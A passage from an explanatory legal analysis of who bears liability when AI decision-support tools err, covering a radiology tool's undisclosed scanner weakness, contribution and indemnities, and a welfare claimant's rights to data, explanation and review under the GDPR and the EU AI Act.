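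| She signed without opening the image | The company has a serious argument, unless it promoted the tool as a way to skip readings |
| She knew the tool failed on such scans and trusted it anyway | The chain is probably broken |

The EU directive is less favourable to the company. If a defect and a third party's failure both contributed to the harm, the third party's failure doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. Her own fault can reduce her compensation, but a patient usually plays no part in reading her scan. Her doctor's carelessness doesn't reduce her damages under English law either.

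The professional's failure can even be evidence of a defect. Under both the British Act and the EU directive, whether a product is defective depends partly on how people can reasonably be expected to use it. Suppose the tool puts a green tick on every unflagged scan, hides scores just below the cut-off and comes with a brochure advertising reading times of a few seconds, but the manual tells radiologists to read every image in full. The company has then designed and sold the tool for the quick reading that it warns against in the manual. According to the directive's preamble, warnings alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

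Whether a tool is defective should depend on whether the company could have prevented overreliance at a reasonable cost, not merely on whether some people trust it too much. This test is close to one of the Law Commission's principles and to the American test of a reasonable alternative design. Suppose a tool misses ten cases, and radiologists find four of them when they see its green tick first. If the software makes them record their own finding before it shows the tick, they find seven in the same reading time.

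The second design would prevent three missed cases a year if radiologists still accepted correct flags as often. They might not, because people who judged first in the veterinary experiment described earlier also agreed less with correct advice. If the new screen led radiologists to dismiss four more of the 90 correct flags, the hospital would miss one more case overall. A patient who claims that the screen was defective therefore needs evidence about both kinds of error, and the company is best placed to have tested for them.

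### The undisclosed scanner weakness

Suppose the company's tests showed that its tool finds 90% of disease on one make of scanner but only 60% on another. The company told hospitals that sensitivity was 90% and didn't mention the difference. The invented hospital uses the second make. Among 10,000 of its scans, 100 show disease, and the tool misses 40 of these rather than the 10 expected at 90% sensitivity. About 1 in 236 unflagged scans shows disease, but the radiologists believe the figure is 1 in 940.

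The company's negligence is fairly clear. It knew about the errors and the harm they could cause. It also knew radiologists would have trouble detecting the errors, because it had withheld information they needed to know where to look. Mandagere notes that the taskforce cites *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), a Canadian case about a ruptured breast implant, as an example of liability divided between doctor and supplier. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a manufacturer can't rely on the doctor as an intermediary if it hasn't told the doctor what it knows. It also held that the patient didn't have to prove her doctor would have passed the warning on.

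The defence that a radiologist was meant to check the scans is therefore weak. The attention she gave unflagged scans may have been reasonable given the accuracy the company claimed. The company's position would be stronger if the hospital's local tests had revealed the weakness and nobody acted on it, because the hospital would then resemble the employer who left the dangerous chisel in use.

Causation is harder to prove, and it depends on what the company should have done instead. Suppose radiologists who trust the tool find 40% of the cases it misses, and a warning would have raised this to 70% by making them read these scans more closely. Suppose also that they never dismiss a correct flag.

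| What the company did | Missed by the tool | Found by radiologists | Never reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said nothing | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Warned the hospital | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Corrected the software to reach 90% | 10 | 4 | 6 |

If the company's only fault was failing to give a warning, a warning would have saved 12 of the 24 patients. Each patient therefore has a 50% chance of being one of the 12, and English law requires more than 50%. If the company's fault was failing to correct the software before selling it for this scanner, a correction would have led to a diagnosis for 18 of the 24, which raises each patient's chance to 75%. The patient's lawyers should therefore look for evidence that a correction was feasible. They could also argue that an honest warning would have led the hospital to buy a different product.

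Under the EU directive, the patient has several ways to prove a defect. Chambers and Partners' *Defective by design* explains that in *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's highest court held that a pacemaker or implantable defibrillator from a product group with an abnormally high risk of failure could count as defective without proof that the individual device was faulty. This reasoning fits software well, because copies of the same software share the same weakness. EU device law also requires manufacturers to disclose relevant limitations in the instructions. If a manufacturer broke that rule and thereby exposed the patient to the risk that harmed her, a court should presume a defect.

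The directive keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but a company that found the weakness in its own tests can't use that defence. In Great Britain, the Law Commission's principles on warnings would cover this case well, but under the present Act the patient probably can't rely on them if the hospital downloaded the software. She would have to prove negligence instead, and the best evidence of it is in the company's test files.

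### Contribution and indemnities

A patient who could sue both the hospital and the company may sue only the hospital, because it is easier to find and more likely to be able to pay. The hospital then has two ways to pass on some of the cost. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, it can ask a court to make anyone else liable for the same damage pay a fair share. In *Webb*, the court assigned 75% of the liability for the amputation to the hospital trust and 25% to the employer. The hospital can also claim under an indemnity, which is a promise in the purchase contract that the company will cover specified losses.

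A hospital can claim contribution from the company without having a contract with it, but only if the company is also liable to the patient. If the developer of a general-purpose model owed the patient no duty, it can't be made to contribute. An indemnity can cover that situation, which helps explain why Clyde & Co calls strong indemnities in NHS procurement contracts crucial.

Contracts can also restrict what the hospital recovers from the company. Suppose the patient in the scanner case wins £400,000 from the hospital and a court finds the company 75% responsible. The hospital would normally recover £300,000. But if the purchase contract validly caps all the company's payments, including contributions, at £50,000, the hospital bears the other £350,000. The cap doesn't bind the patient, who never agreed to it and could have sued the company for the full amount. The EU directive also forbids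 manufacturers from using contracts to exclude or limit their liability to injured people.

The company may have a similar problem with its own suppliers. A&O Shearman describes application developers as a "squeezed middle" between their customers and the developers of the models they build on. A small imaging company might promise to indemnify a hospital fully for errors while the supplier of its underlying model accepts almost no liability. If several hospitals claimed at once, the company could become insolvent and its indemnities worthless. A hospital therefore has reason to require proof of insurance as well as an indemnity.

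Indemnities usually have conditions, and the company may insist that the hospital follow the instructions for use. If those require a radiologist to read every image in full, a hospital that allows 90 seconds per scan may lose the indemnity. The contract should specify how much reading time the company considers sufficient and require the company to report any weakness it discovers in the tool. The hospital could then check before signing whether it can afford to use the tool on those terms.

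## The affected person's right to know, object and be heard

When a welfare office wrongly refuses a claimant her benefit, she usually wants the benefit rather than damages. She may have no loss that a court would compensate, and the error may not have been caused by carelessness. She can still demand accountability, which here means that the office must justify the refusal to someone with the power to reverse it.

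Suppose a claimant lives in an EU country, and her bank records show a single insurance payment of €1,800. The office's software misclassifies it as monthly earnings and gives her an eligibility score of 35 out of 100 instead of 82. A caseworker sees the score, but not the reason for it, and refuses the claim.

### Learning that the office used a tool

A refusal letter may not mention that software was used in the decision. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions, but it is unclear whether this duty extends beyond the solely automated decisions that Article 22 covers to those a caseworker signs.

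The AI Act's notice rule is wider. Article 26(11), as reproduced by the consultancy activeMind.legal, applies to deployers of Annex III systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions" about people. *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, also includes cases where the system only provides support. The office will therefore have to tell the claimant about its tool even if a caseworker decides every case. This duty does not apply before 2 December 2027, and it only requires the office to say that it uses the tool on her, not what score she got.

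Another paragraph of Article 26 in the European Commission's text requires public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems. An advice charity might then find out about a tool that refusal letters don't mention.

The claimant can use Article 15 of the GDPR without waiting for any of this. It lets her ask the office for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, however it made the decision. That includes data the office generated itself, such as a score. National law can restrict access, for instance to protect a fraud investigation. The patient in the scan example could make the same request under UK law, but she will get a score only if the hospital kept one.

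### What the office has to explain

A claimant who is given only a score of 35 can't tell what went wrong. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and the leading case on that phrase is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

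An expert appointed by that court wanted the company to disclose the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company was telling the truth.

The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. It must let them understand which of their data the company used and how. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person couldn't follow either. The court suggested that telling someone how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

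For the benefit claimant, such an explanation could say in one sentence that the software counted €1,800 as monthly earnings and that her score would have been 82 without that entry. She would then know what to dispute. But an explanation of this kind can mislead even when it is true. If a different postcode would have raised her score to 60, an office that mentioned only the payment would be concealing that the tool penalises people for where they live. The explanation also would not show how often the tool is wrong about other claimants.

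According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret. The claimant may not see everything, but an independent body can check whether the company's account is true.

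### When a caseworker formally decides

The right to an explanation that CK won applies only to automated decisions. If the caseworker drew strongly on the score, the claimant can try to argue that the SCHUFA judgment, which concerned credit, also covers welfare. If the caseworker studied the file and reached her own view, the GDPR doesn't guarantee an explanation of the software's logic. A more thorough review by the caseworker therefore leaves the claimant with fewer special rights, even though the software's mistake may still have influenced the refusal.

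*Article 86* of the AI Act gives a person the right to ask a deployer to explain an AI tool's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that the deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most Annex III systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. The patient in the scan example couldn't use it even in the EU, because the tool in her case isn't on the Annex III list.

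It is less clear when people can start relying on Article 86. The 2026 amendments postponed the classification rules and the deployer's duties to December 2027, but left Article 86 on the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026, under *Article 113*. The claimant could therefore argue that Article 86 already applies, since it refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III.

The transitional rule for older systems in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the office a strong reply. Read literally, the rule excludes every tool in use today. Until a court decides otherwise, the claimant can't count on Article 86 before the August 2030 deadline for public authorities, unless the office's tool is new or redesigned.

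| Right | Software decides, or the caseworker draws strongly on it | Caseworker really decides |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of her data, including the score (GDPR, Article 15) | Yes | Yes |
| Correction of wrong data (GDPR, Article 16) | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of the logic (GDPR, Article 15(1)(h)) | Yes, if SCHUFA extends to welfare | Not guaranteed |
| Human review (GDPR, Article 22(3)) | Only if the decision rests on a contract or consent | No |
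| Notice of the tool (AI Act, Article 26(11)) | December 2027 at the earliest | December 2027 at the earliest |
| Explanation of the tool's role (AI Act, Article 86) | Start date uncertain; yields to the GDPR right | Start date uncertain |

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an analysis arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the GDPR right. That is fair for refusals that software makes alone. Article 86 matters more for decision support, because an organisation can't avoid it just by having a person sign the decision.

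### Correcting the data and reaching a second person

Once the claimant has the explanation, she can use Article 16 of the GDPR to have the payment recorded as a single sum. But correcting the entry doesn't reopen her claim, so she also needs someone to decide it again.

When an automated decision rests on a contract or explicit consent, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives the person affected the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A welfare office usually acts under legislation instead, so the claimant depends on the safeguards in that legislation. The GDPR requires these safeguards to be suitable, and its preamble lists human intervention among them.

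The UK safeguards that replaced this rule in February 2026 don't depend on why the organisation automated the decision. Under Article 22C of the UK GDPR, an organisation that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards don't apply if the caseworker was meaningfully involved.

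A British claimant would therefore usually do better with the ordinary appeal system, which does not consider how the office reached its decision. She first asks the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider. If it refuses again, she can appeal to an independent tribunal, which looks at the evidence afresh.

A second reviewer may repeat the first one's mistake. Suppose the software wrongly recommends refusing 100 claims. In 50 of them, the file contains a clue to the error, and a caseworker notices the error 90% of the time. In the other 50, there is no clue, and she notices it only 10% of the time. The first caseworker therefore catches 45 + 5 = 50 of the errors. The 50 she misses are mostly the hard ones, 45 without a clue and five with one.

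If all 50 claimants ask for a review and an equally good colleague reads the same files, she corrects 4.5 mistakes of each kind on average, or nine in total. So a caseworker who catches half of the mistakes in fresh files catches only 18% of those a colleague has already missed. The score could lower that figure further if it makes the second reviewer trust the refusal.

New information changes the result much more than a new reviewer does. If every claimant's letter made the mistake as obvious as a clue in the file does, the second caseworker would correct 45 of the 50. The right to be heard is therefore at least as valuable as the right to a human reviewer. In its consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asks whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm and can contact the person about an odd entry. Its examples are a misplaced comma that makes an amount look fraudulent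 and an address field left empty because the person's address is protected. The authority wrote the draft mainly for checks before a decision, but it considers the same points relevant when someone asks for a review afterwards.

An office could also hide the score from the second reviewer until she has reached a view. If the software has found a genuine discrepancy that people tend to overlook, she should see it before she finishes, stated as a fact about the payment rather than as a score.

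### A clinician before the refusal

Some American states require a qualified person to assess a case before it is refused, instead of offering human review afterwards. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since 1 January 2025, forbids health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

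The law covers insurers that California regulates. It generally doesn't cover Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for older and disabled Americans, or employers that pay for their workers' care themselves. A December 2025 executive order directed the US Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

The duty to consider the patient's circumstances is the most important part, because a rule that required only a doctor's signature would have allowed the near-instant reviews reported in the Cigna case. But a patient can't tell from a denial letter how long the doctor spent on the review. Californians can take many such denials to an independent medical review, where outside clinicians decide. This helps with the problem of the second reviewer, provided the clinicians examine the patient's records and not just the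 insurer's summary.

### Regulators and courts

If the office ignores the claimant, she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court under the GDPR, and she can authorise a non-profit organisation to act for her. The authority can order the office to disclose or correct her data, but it doesn't award benefits, so for those she needs the welfare appeal system or an administrative court. An explanation helps in those proceedings too. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), on the website of Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium), says an explanation is often the prerequisite for claiming compensation or taking legal action.

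Article 85 of the AI Act, which also applies from August 2026, adds a right to complain to the market surveillance authority. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains that any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can use it. A charity could therefore complain about a tool without finding a claimant willing to be named. But the authority only has to take complaints into account in its surveillance work, so it may investigate the software and leave the refusal as it is. Until the high-risk duties apply, an office also has far fewer obligations under the Act to breach.

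Since June 2026, organisations in the UK have had to provide a way for people to complain to them about their handling of personal data, and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. Complaining this way is cheap for the claimant, but the organisation investigates its own conduct.

### What appeal figures can show

Few people use such routes, at least in American health insurance, where unusually detailed figures are available. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests for advance approval of care, according to a 2025 report by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

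KFF also examined private plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, in 2023. Their customers appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims for care within the insurer's network, and the insurers upheld 56% of the denials they reconsidered. Neither set of figures separates decisions that involved software from those that didn't.

It is tempting to conclude that about 80% of the Medicare Advantage denials were wrong. Let *a* be the share of refusals that people appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed and *u* the unknown error rate among refusals that nobody appeals. If every successful appeal corrects an error and every failed one confirms a correct refusal, then

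error rate for all refusals = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

For Medicare Advantage, *a* × *r* is about 0.096. The overall error rate would be about 10% if none of the unappealed denials were wrong, and about 98% if all of them were. The success rate is compatible with almost any figure in between. The figure alleged in the nH Predict case narrows the range even less, because far fewer of those patients appealed. The assumptions behind this range are also generous, because some appeals succeed only after a doctor sends a document that the insurer never had.

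An organisation can estimate *u* by rechecking a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would give the error rate to within about five percentage points.

Michigan's unemployment agency rechecked nearly 63,000 fraud findings that it had made between 2013 and 2015 using a computer system called MiDAS. According to Robert Charette in *IEEE Spectrum* (2018), 85% of the 40,195 findings that the system made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which people had taken part. Both rates cover everyone in the group, including people who never complained. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference between the rates doesn't measure the benefit of human involvement.

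### Complaints as a form of oversight

An affected person can oversee a decision better than the professional in one respect, because she knows facts about her life that neither the software nor the caseworker has. The claimant, for example, knows that she received €1,800 only once, and she has a strong reason to look for the mistake. Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, she mainly lacks causal power. Rights to contest a decision partly supply it. *Section 4*, a guide to the AI Act's remedies, describes these rights as the most likely source of scrutiny that doesn't begin with a regulator. One complaint can also help many people, as when CK's dispute over a small phone contract clarified the right to an explanation across the EU.

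But her case also shows how long this kind of oversight can take. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had given her too little information, and the ruling became final. The authority responsible for enforcing it then refused to act, although the company had disclosed nothing more. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, and the case still had to return to the court in Vienna. A claimant who can't pay her rent can't wait five years, and she may also be ill, speak the language poorly or fear that complaining will draw attention to her other benefits.

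The burden is unfair to her and also distorts what the office learns. Suppose the tool wrongly refuses 50 claimants who find official letters easy to deal with and 100 who don't. If 40% of the first group complain and 5% of the second, the office receives 20 complaints from the first group and five from the second. If it judged by complaints, it would conclude that the tool wrongly refuses four times as many people in the first group as in the second, when the tool actually refuses half as many. Some errors produce no complaints at all. A claimant whom the tool wrongly approves won't object, and a patient doesn't know she has reason to object when a tool misses a problem on her scan.

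Complaints are therefore useful for finding particular mistakes, but a low number of them is poor evidence that a tool works. An office that treats it as proof of accuracy is relying on the people with the least time, money and information to test its software. The office should check unappealed refusals itself, and keep paying existing claimants while it reviews a disputed decision to stop their benefit. When a complaint reveals that the software treats single payments as earnings, the office can also search its records for every refusal that followed such a payment and reopen them all, without waiting for each claimant to write.
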